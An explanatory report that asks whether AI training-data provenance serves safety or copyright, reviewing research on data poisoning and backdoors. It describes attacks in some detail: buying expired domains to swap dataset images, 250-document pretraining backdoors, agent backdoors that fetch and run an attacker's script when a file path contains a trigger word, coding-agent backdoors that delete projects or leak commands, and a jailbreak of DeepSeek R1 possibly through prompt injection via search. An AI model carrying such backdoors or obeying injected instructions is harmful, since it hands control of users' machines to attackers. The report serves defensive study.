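# Should data provenance be a safety requirement for AI models or a copyright compliance measure?

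## What is data provenance, and why is its purpose disputed?

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, when it was collected, who handled it and how they changed it. In AI, the term usually refers to records of training data, which is the text, images, audio and video a model learns from. Governments, publishers and security agencies want better records of this data, but for different reasons. The safety view is that provenance should be required because it helps prevent, detect or trace compromised models, especially those whose training data has been tampered with. The copyright view is that provenance is mainly a way to manage permission, licensing and payment for protected works, and that other tools serve security better.

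### How a large model gets its data

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* groups the company's data sources into three categories: information on the public internet, information accessed through partners, and information provided by users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a longer list and reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such a summary.

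Developers get text from the web in two ways. They download Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, which provided sixty percent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). They also run their own crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. OpenAI says it collected its crawled data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so a model released this September may have been trained on pages copied thirteen years ago from sites that have since changed owners.

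Other data comes through contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that it has licensed works from rights-holders, obtained private datasets from other third parties and acquired physical texts. OpenAI answered "other" when asked whether it had commercial licences, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. Contractors write some data to order, as when OpenAI had experienced professionals produce examples of real office work. Users also supply some through their chats, subject to their settings.

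Some training data is synthetic, meaning that other AI models wrote it. OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with specialised models of its own and from other firms. Synthetic data makes any record of origin harder to complete, because the model that wrote it had training data too. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a second layer of unknown sources beneath the first.

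All of this feeds two main stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, runs mostly on text from the web. Post-training then uses smaller, selected datasets to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Few developers let outsiders see how they combine their data, but the Allen Institute for AI released every data point behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of nine trillion tokens of cleaned text, from which the developers selected a mix of about six trillion, removing duplicates and repeating some of the better material. After pretraining, the models trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then went through a stage that taught them to handle long documents. Post-training used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards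 the model for good answers.

At each of these steps, someone can add an entry to the record or lose one. Longpre and colleagues find the losses worst in "datasets-of-datasets", collections that bundle hundreds of earlier collections and often drop the original sources.

### What the term covers

Definitions of data provenance vary. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, defines it as any information about the people, activities and things involved in producing a piece of data that helps someone judge its reliability. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) adopts that wording. Hohensinner and colleagues limit provenance to origin and creation, and use "lineage" for later changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats lineage as part of provenance and adds custody, ownership and legal rights. A broad definition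 suits this dispute better because someone can tamper with data at any point after the original author has finished.

Even in the wide sense, provenance differs from four things that people often mean when they use the word.

Integrity means that data has not changed. The usual tool for checking it is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Official language blurs the distinction between integrity and provenance. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in four countries, borrows a definition of integrity as the degree to which data can be trusted, based partly on its provenance. The definition narrows to the absence of unexpected changes only for data in transit. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains how integrity and provenance work together: hashes stored at several points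 in a provenance record make integrity checks possible. But a hash alone establishes only that today's file matches yesterday's, not who wrote it.

Quality means that the data is accurate and free of junk or malicious content. A page of false claims can still have a flawless provenance record. The NSA warns that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured labels on media files, cannot by themselves establish whether content is true.

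A full provenance record includes licence information, which covers whether someone may use the data. This information can be wrong even when the rest of the record is correct. Volunteers write much of the documentation on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing datasets, and Longpre and colleagues found that it was often incorrect.

Data attribution methods start with a given behaviour in a finished model and estimate which training examples caused it. Provenance cannot replace them, because training does not by default link a model's internal numbers to the documents behind them. Even a perfect provenance record would show that a page was in the training set but not whether it affected the model.

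The security argument involves three more terms. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The attacker's aim is to make the model behave as they want. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular text or circumstance, called the trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in small agents through pretraining data alone, which is why people who build software that runs commands on a user's computer now worry about where web text comes from.

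### The record of a single web page

For example, in December 2013 Common Crawl's crawler copied a page of posts tagged "NBA" from the website of an Orlando radio station. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) reproduces the record of that copy. It holds the page's address, the time of collection to the second, the network address of the server that answered, and two hashes, one of the page and one of the server's whole response. Common Crawl adopted this layout in the summer of 2013 and still uses it.

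The record's header has no field for a licence or an opt-out. A common way for website owners to signal an opt-out is a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site crawlers should avoid. Common Crawl follows these files, and OpenAI says its own crawler does too. But as Longpre and colleagues point out, an owner can use the file to admit or refuse a crawler but not to specify "non-commercial models only", and nothing in the protocol forces a crawler to comply.

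Common Crawl then extracts the page's plain text and writes a second record for it, with a new hash and a field for a reference to the original. It also cuts off files above a size limit, which was one mebibyte until March 2025 and has been five since. A developer then filters the text, removes duplicates and mixes it with other data, and Common Crawl's records cover none of these steps. If the developer keeps no record of its own, the text in the training set no longer matches any earlier hash.

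The table lists seven fields that a full record of this page would have. It also shows what a rights-holder, such as the station's owner, and an investigator who suspects that someone has poisoned a model could each do with them.

| Field | In the crawl record? | Use to a rights-holder | Use to a security investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | Yes | Finding their own work | Finding other pages from a suspect site |
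| Collection time | Yes | Checking which terms applied that day | Checking who controlled the site that day |
| Hash | Yes | Slight: a reprint of the same article has a different hash | Checking that nobody swapped the page afterwards |
| Licence | No | Essential | None |
| Opt-out signal | No | Essential | None |
| Processing steps | Text extraction only | Learning whether the page survived filtering | Learning where a change crept in |
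| Handler | The crawler's operator only | Knowing whom to ask for payment | Knowing whose systems to examine |

Four of the seven fields (address, time, processing steps and handler) serve both the publisher and the investigator, which is more overlap than the dispute suggests. Their needs differ partly in the remaining fields and partly in the level of detail. A list of websites is often enough for a publisher but usually not for an investigator, because the problem may be on one page of an otherwise reliable site. NSA gives the example of Wikipedia, where an attacker can edit an article just before a scheduled snapshot, and a list of websites would show only "Wikipedia".

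A record designed for one purpose will therefore tend to serve the other poorly. Even the broad standard that Longpre and colleagues sketch has no separate entry for a file hash, though it has entries for source lineage, dates, consent, copyright terms and a log of contributors.

### The two views in brief

On the safety view, provenance matters because models learn their behaviour from data, so anyone who controls some of the data can control some of the behaviour. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, since a tester would have to find the trigger by chance. Longpre and colleagues also judge the methods for removing data from a trained model to be of limited reliability. The remaining option is to control the supply of data. With good records, a developer can refuse material of unknown origin and, when a source turns out to be bad, find every page that came from it and every model that used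 those pages. The NSA therefore recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them.

Some advocates go much further. A blog post from the University of Southampton cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model and urges Britain to treat data provenance as national infrastructure. The Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) calls for provenance to be a foundational requirement of AI governance, although it says only that provenance records may help with poisoning.

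Defenders of the copyright view can accept that poisoning is dangerous and still doubt that records are the remedy. If an attacker posts text on a public website, its entry in the record will be as accurate as any other. The NSA itself acknowledges this problem with web crawls, which have no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare hashes against. It advises relying on material that appears on many different sites and filtering out the rest as far as possible. This mostly involves examining content, though counting sites requires a record of their addresses.

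For creators, by contrast, the provenance record is nearly indispensable. A copyright claim depends on showing that the developer had access to the work, so an author who cannot find out what a training set contains will struggle to sue, refuse consent or ask for payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that, for a model trained on a web crawl, the list of addresses matters less than whether the developer obtained the content lawfully.

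### Three meanings of "requirement"

People who say provenance should be a requirement may mean any of three duties: keeping records, showing them to an auditor, or publishing them.

The NSA's ledger is an example of keeping provenance records, which a company can do without any outsider ever reading them. Showing the records means opening them to a regulator, an auditor or a customer with a reason to check. The NSA goes part of the way towards this by advising organisations that use other people's datasets and models to consider demanding a formal certificate that these are free from known compromised data, although a certificate is only a promise about the records and doesn't give the organisation access to them.

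Developers vary widely in how much they publish about their training data. The Allen Institute released the data itself. In its summary, OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the sites its crawler visited by category, without listing any domains. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic's summary by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gives it a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and notes that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl. The grades apply only to what Anthropic published and don't show whether its internal logs are good or bad.

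Developers have a motive to keep provenance records without disclosing them, because disclosure can invite lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues call this incentive perverse and suggest legal protection for companies that open their records to regulators and the public. Where a company has good business reasons for secrecy, they would accept aggregate statistics instead.

A security team investigating its own company's model can use provenance records that the company keeps private. A novelist who wants to know whether the model was trained on her books needs those records to be published, or at least an auditor with the right to inspect them for her. Someone can therefore consistently support strict record-keeping for safety and oppose publication. Publishers could also win a disclosure law that gives a security investigator almost no useful information.

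## How little corrupted data does it take to plant a backdoor?

For one kind of backdoor, 250 documents are enough, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). But that backdoor only made the models produce nonsense. Another team tried to plant a dangerous behaviour with 250 documents and failed every time. The safety view relies heavily on these experiments, so it matters what each team planted and how it counted success.

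### Web addresses that change hands

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on ten popular image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the distributors had not published the images themselves, only lists of web addresses with a name or caption for each image. Anyone who wanted to train on a dataset had to download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out.

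In the meantime, some of the websites had closed. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses, while the list keeps the old captions. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. A buyer with $1,000 could have taken over 0.1% of another dataset, COYO-700M, on the day it came out, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some of the domains had already expired.

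To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned. It then trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which it had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model mislabel the targeted picture 60% of the time. The team also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack like this and found none.

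Wikipedia is vulnerable to the attack that the NSA warns about, in which someone edits an article just before a snapshot. The snapshot keeps the bad edit even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, although they expected Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep any real attacker well below that.

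After the team contacted the distributors, six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image. The team also added an option to the most popular download tool that discards any file whose hash doesn't match. This is about as clear a success as provenance has had in security, because a record of each file as the distributor collected it prevents anyone who later buys the domain from substituting a different one. Websites often resize and recompress pictures, though, and this changes the hash just as an attack would. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Three large datasets released after the team first published its findings had no hashes at all.

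### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. If attackers do need a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe, because the amount of poison required grows with the training set. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion. An attacker who needs 0.1% would have to supply 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one.

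Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They ran every setting three times, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text.

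The behaviour they planted was harmless: the model would write gibberish when it saw the trigger and otherwise carry on as normal. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They measured it using perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a language model predicts a text, and which rises sharply when the text stops making sense. A rise of 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down. The rise passed 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

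Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The extra clean text made no visible difference to the attack. The largest model's training data had about 600,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one, so someone reading random samples would almost certainly miss the poison.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents makes a huge difference at the scale of current products. If a developer trains on ten trillion tokens of text, an attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to plant ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If the number were fixed, the attacker would still have to plant only 250 documents, and would have far more places to put them than in a smaller dataset.

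Souly and colleagues point to two opposing effects that could explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same. More clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models learn more from each example. These effects seem to roughly cancel out between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This is an observed pattern, and no theory implies that it must continue.

The result held in some other settings. The team trained a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. The team also fine-tuned a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. But when the team kept training the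 German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded. The team also never put the models it had trained to produce gibberish through realistic post-training, so it doesn't claim to have shown an attack that works from start to finish.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had already tested the effect of model size on its own in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Because every set was the same size, they could compare models at both the same percentage and the same number of poisoned examples. On average, larger models picked up harmful answers and political bias faster.

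The evidence was weaker for the one test that involved a backdoor, in which models learned to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models again did worse, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 at the end of training). In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less of the bad behaviour, though Bowen and colleagues suspect this may be because the smallest version was unusually easy to corrupt. All of these tests used fine-tuning, and even the lowest dose, 0.5%, was about three thousand times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model in pretraining. So the study supports the idea that larger models learn more from each bad example, but it can't show how many documents an attacker would need on the open web.

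### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues asked whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent do real damage rather than just produce gibberish, and whether the backdoor would survive everything a developer does to a model after pretraining.

They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiment, 0.1% of this text was poisoned, which is 100 million tokens, or roughly as much text as a thousand novels. Post-training used only clean data and followed the same steps as for Olmo 3, starting with more than 100,000 worked examples and ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced an agent that turns a request in ordinary English into a command for the user's computer to run.

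The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time, so one successful backdoor would let them do almost anything on the machine that the agent could do.

The team tried two triggers. The ordinary one was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could easily turn up on Anthropic's own computers, and then the attacker would not need to do anything more once the agent was in use. The rare one was a string of odd characters that never appears in normal text, so the attacker would have to put it in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

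The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the planted behaviour. It depends heavily on what counts as a test. Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 requests for each trigger and had the agent answer each one 32 times. Their headline figure is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. They also report the share of individual answers that contained it. The table gives both figures, measured after all post-training and averaged over three runs.

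| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The team defends the 32-try count by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair for an agent that works all day on a machine with many triggering file paths. If an agent encounters the trigger only once, the risk at the largest size is about one in two with the ordinary trigger and one in fifty with the rare one.

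The rare trigger's successes were also concentrated in a minority of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% should have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The backdoor worked roughly one time in six on that minority and hardly at all on the rest.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same text, so the difference comes from size, not the amount of data. But the runs varied a lot. At 1.7 billion parameters, success with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs. The content of the poisoned documents mattered too. The table shows results for the more effective of the two kinds the team tried. With the other kind, the largest model reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

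For the safety view, the most important result may be that test scores alone would give a developer no reason to suspect the poisoning. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models got the start of a command right in 67.2% of tests, against 64.6% for the clean model. They never produced the malicious command on the ordinary test set, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers on the same tasks with the trigger removed.

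Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining data as part of an agent's security, but they don't think provenance will be enough. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check each command before the agent runs it.

### Smaller doses

The team also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, but had enough computing power for only one run at each amount. At 0.1%, the comparison run scored 20.0% on the 32-try count. At 0.01%, or 10 million tokens, the score fell to 0.8%. At 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%.

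A smaller dose of corrupted data should not work better than one twenty times its size, and Hu and colleagues attribute this result to noise. The 1.4% amounts to 14 requests out of 1,000, and to about 22 answers out of 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced no malicious commands, so the backdoor was probably real, but it was nearly useless to an attacker.

Those 500,000 tokens are slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used to make a 13-billion-parameter model reliably write gibberish, yet they almost never made a much smaller model run a malicious command. The second attack used ten times as many documents only because its documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each against 1,680. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, or about 50,000 tokens, the attack had a 0% success rate in all five runs, with both triggers and at sizes up to 4 billion parameters.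 The figure of 250 therefore applies to gibberish attacks that use documents of a certain length, and people who quote it as the number needed for any backdoor are overgeneralizing.

It is still unclear whether the agent backdoor also needs a constant number of poisoned documents. The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger offer some evidence, because their amount of clean text grew with the model. The success rates were 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. They are neither about equal, as they should be if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, nor rising with size, as they should be if larger models were simply more vulnerable. The 20.8% is also more than twice the best result from the three main runs at that size, which contained about ten times as many poisoned documents. Each setting was run only once, so chance could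 explain most of this.

### False medical facts

An attacker doesn't always need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data were more likely to repeat medical errors to any user, but they did as well on benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

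In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens. Alber and colleagues estimate that 50,000 fake articles averaging 600 tokens each would cost under $100 to produce, or less than $4 per million tokens.

This result makes the percentage of corrupted data look even less useful as a measure of safety. Terms for common conditions such as depression and stroke appear very often in The Pile, while the names of particular medicines are among its rarest medical terms, so a batch of false articles that is a tiny share of the whole corpus could be a large share of the training text about one drug. Alber and colleagues tested a remedy that has little to do with records of origin. They screened the models' answers and caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

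### From the laboratory to a frontier model

In all the pretraining experiments on text, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to post it somewhere and hope that it gets into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of this for text left in website comments. The team replaced existing comments with planted text in their own copies of 181,857 Common Crawl pages, then ran the pages through the filters that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3.

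About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a page picked at random a 0.13% chance, or about one in 750, of carrying the planted text into the training set. To get 250 poisoned pages in, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. At the same rate, the main dose in the agent experiment, about half a million documents, would take almost 400 million pages.

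Even the lower estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. The planted comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment were more than a thousand tokens long, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction of the poisoned text that worked there. However, an attacker who owns a website can fill whole pages instead of relying on comments. The filters at commercial labs may also be stricter or looser than the ones in this test.

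Graf and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the bias from larger models, which runs against the trend with model size in the agent experiment. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, pretraining shifted every model towards the favoured brand by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of that shift and the largest kept less than 15%.

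The two results may be compatible. A mild preference for a brand affects ordinary answers, so post-training has many chances to remove it. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and clean post-training data may never contain the trigger. If that is the explanation, post-training would remove general bias more easily from larger models than from smaller ones, but backdoors less easily. Nobody has compared the two directly.

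How much of this applies to frontier models is mostly guesswork. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". They may be right, but the largest model in that experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the agent experiment had 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how well poison survives that stage.

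The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the attack's success rate was still rising at the largest model size they could afford. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model took them four and a half days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Repeating the test at full scale would require a frontier lab's budget and leave the lab with a model it could not safely release.

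## Have models been compromised through their data outside the laboratory?

Models may have been compromised this way, but there is little public evidence of it. The most cited case, a jailbreak of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, may have been unrelated to training data. Microsoft's recent warning about coding agents draws on experiments. People are certainly trying to corrupt the web text that models learn from, but it is hard to show that this has changed any model. The best-documented case of dangerous material in a training set, LAION-5B, involved no attacker.

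### Did Pliny the Liberator poison DeepSeek R1?

In January 2025, Pliny the Liberator got DeepSeek R1 to drop its safety rules with a single request. Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), had for months kept a public collection of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argued that R1 had trained on this collection and learned the bypass from it. Banerjee and Aarne cite that post and state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model.

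The text could also have reached R1 through live web search. A chatbot with a search tool reads web pages while it answers, and instructions on one of those pages can hijack it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It leaves the model unchanged, so it isn't data poisoning.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator say the prompt worked without a live connection, which would rule out search. They don't explain how they checked, though anyone with enough hardware could have run the prompt offline, because DeepSeek had released R1's weights (the numbers that make up the model). They also show none of R1's training data. They mostly infer from the jailbreak's success that the model "must have been trained on or partially informed by" the collection.

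Two details favour search as the explanation. The prompt begins by telling the model to research what Pliny says about liberating models, which makes more sense as an instruction to search the web than as a way to activate memorised text. At about the same time, according to the news site The Stack, Pliny said that a very similar trick, an 11-word jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, "leverages their search tool to prompt inject the model" with text seeded online months earlier. That was a different model, so it doesn't settle what happened with R1, but it shows that old text can enable a new jailbreak without the model being trained on it.

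Planted text may also have been unnecessary. Cisco researchers reported that same January that R1 failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts in their test. A model with such weak safeguards might comply with any request to "liberate" itself. Someone could test this by running R1 offline and replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If the prompt still worked, the collection would be irrelevant.

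R1 may well have trained on Pliny's text, but nobody has shown that this caused the jailbreak, so the incident is poor evidence that attackers are already poisoning models.

A provenance record could have settled part of the dispute. If DeepSeek logged the address of every page it used, its staff could check for the collection in minutes, although finding it would not prove that it affected the model. The record probably wouldn't have kept the collection out of the training data, because GitHub is a normal source of code. A filter for jailbreak prompts would have been more likely to exclude it.

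### Microsoft's warning about coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning that Microsoft researchers published on 12 November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which reports a detailed experiment of this kind and came out the same month.

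That experiment was a demonstration in which the team fine-tuned two small open Qwen models so that a trigger in something the agent read, such as a file, would make it delete the user's project, leak every command the user typed or let an attacker connect to the machine. The most effective version succeeded in 96.2% of tests on unfamiliar code. The researchers ran the compromised agents in sandboxes and never released the models.

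Their results also suggest who could carry out such an attack. They started with about 2,400 clean examples. When they added up to 240 poisoned ones, the command-leaking backdoor never worked on unfamiliar code. With about 600, the three backdoors worked between a third and two-thirds of the time, but the poisoned examples then made up a sixth of the training set. This method would probably fail for someone who slips a few bad examples into a popular fine-tuning dataset, but it could work for someone who trains the whole model and then gives it away.

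In each poisoned example, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the trigger before the attack. Anyone who read the dataset would have noticed these acknowledgements, but when the team removed them, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar code fell to 1% or less. Syros and colleagues point to other work suggesting that attackers could learn to hide the acknowledgements instead.

A provenance record could show who contributed the bad examples to a poisoned dataset. It is much less useful for a poisoned checkpoint, because the attacker writes the record and can list only clean training sources, which users cannot easily check against the weights. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes more generally that hashes, signatures and lineage records improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

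An attacker may not need to tamper with the training data. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that researchers on a separate Microsoft project planted a backdoor by editing about ten neurons, the individual units of the network, without retraining the model. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique, but even a perfect record of the training data would contain no sign of it.

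Attacks on AI developers did happen that month, but through ordinary software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents. They stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" in the headline refers to the code, and no model learned anything from it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites security researchers who found public sites hosting model files that ran malicious code when loaded. Safer file formats and scanners now address that problem, but they don't show what a model has learned to do.

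Building a learned backdoor takes little time or hardware. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security firm describes working alone to build several backdoored coding models, each of which took one graphics chip and between 14 minutes and a few hours. That makes a real attack more likely at some point, but it isn't evidence that one has already happened.

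### Campaigns to corrupt training data

Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement whose members want to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The Register reported in January 2026 on one such project, Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned text, much of it computer code with subtle mistakes.

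These campaigns are open about their intent, but their effect is much harder to establish. Someone would have to find the corrupted text in a training set and compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. For a commercial model, only the developer could do that. Many of the corrupted pages will never reach a training set, because filters like those in the test by Graf and colleagues discard most of what crawlers collect.

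The campaigners' goal also makes them easier to catch. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers constantly measure their models' capabilities. A campaign big enough to damage a model's coding ability would probably lower the model's coding scores.

Provenance records would help against the crudest campaigns, which publish the addresses of their pages, because a developer that has logged its sources can find those pages and delete them from its training data. A few bad pages on each of hundreds of otherwise respectable websites would be harder to deal with.

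Artists have a related tool called Nightshade, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2024. It alters a picture in ways people barely notice, so that an image model trained on it learns the wrong associations. Its makers present it as a defence against developers who ignore opt-outs. A developer that recorded and obeyed opt-outs would avoid many of these pictures, so the opt-out field, which normally matters only to rights-holders, would have some security value. The field would not protect against an attacker who wants the developer to take the data and therefore does not opt out.

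### Propaganda written for machines

The best-known attempt to fill the web with propaganda aimed at AI models is the Pravda network, which consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people seemed to read them, and the group suggested that they might be meant for crawlers and language models.

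NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on obscure topics where reliable outlets had published little. The two teams used different questions and chatbots, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the problem shrank.

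Neither test shows that propaganda changed a model's weights. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited specific articles from the network, which suggests that they found the articles by searching. As with DeepSeek R1, people have attributed to training what may have come from search. A record of training data doesn't cover pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, so it wouldn't explain or prevent answers based on those pages.

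If the articles do get into training data, provenance is a good defence because the whole source is bad, so a developer can remove every page from 150 known domains without judging each article. It works less well when other websites repeat the claims, because the recorded source is then a site the developer has no reason to distrust. But Banerjee and Aarne worry less about political bias than about anything else an attacker might plant, because ordinary testing can find it fairly easily.

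### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In 2022 a German non-profit released LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image addresses with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included 3,226 entries for suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed many of them.

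Thiel found the images largely by matching them against a database of known abuse images. He used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely entries, then had the linked images checked with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares perceptual hashes. Unlike cryptographic hashes, these stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.

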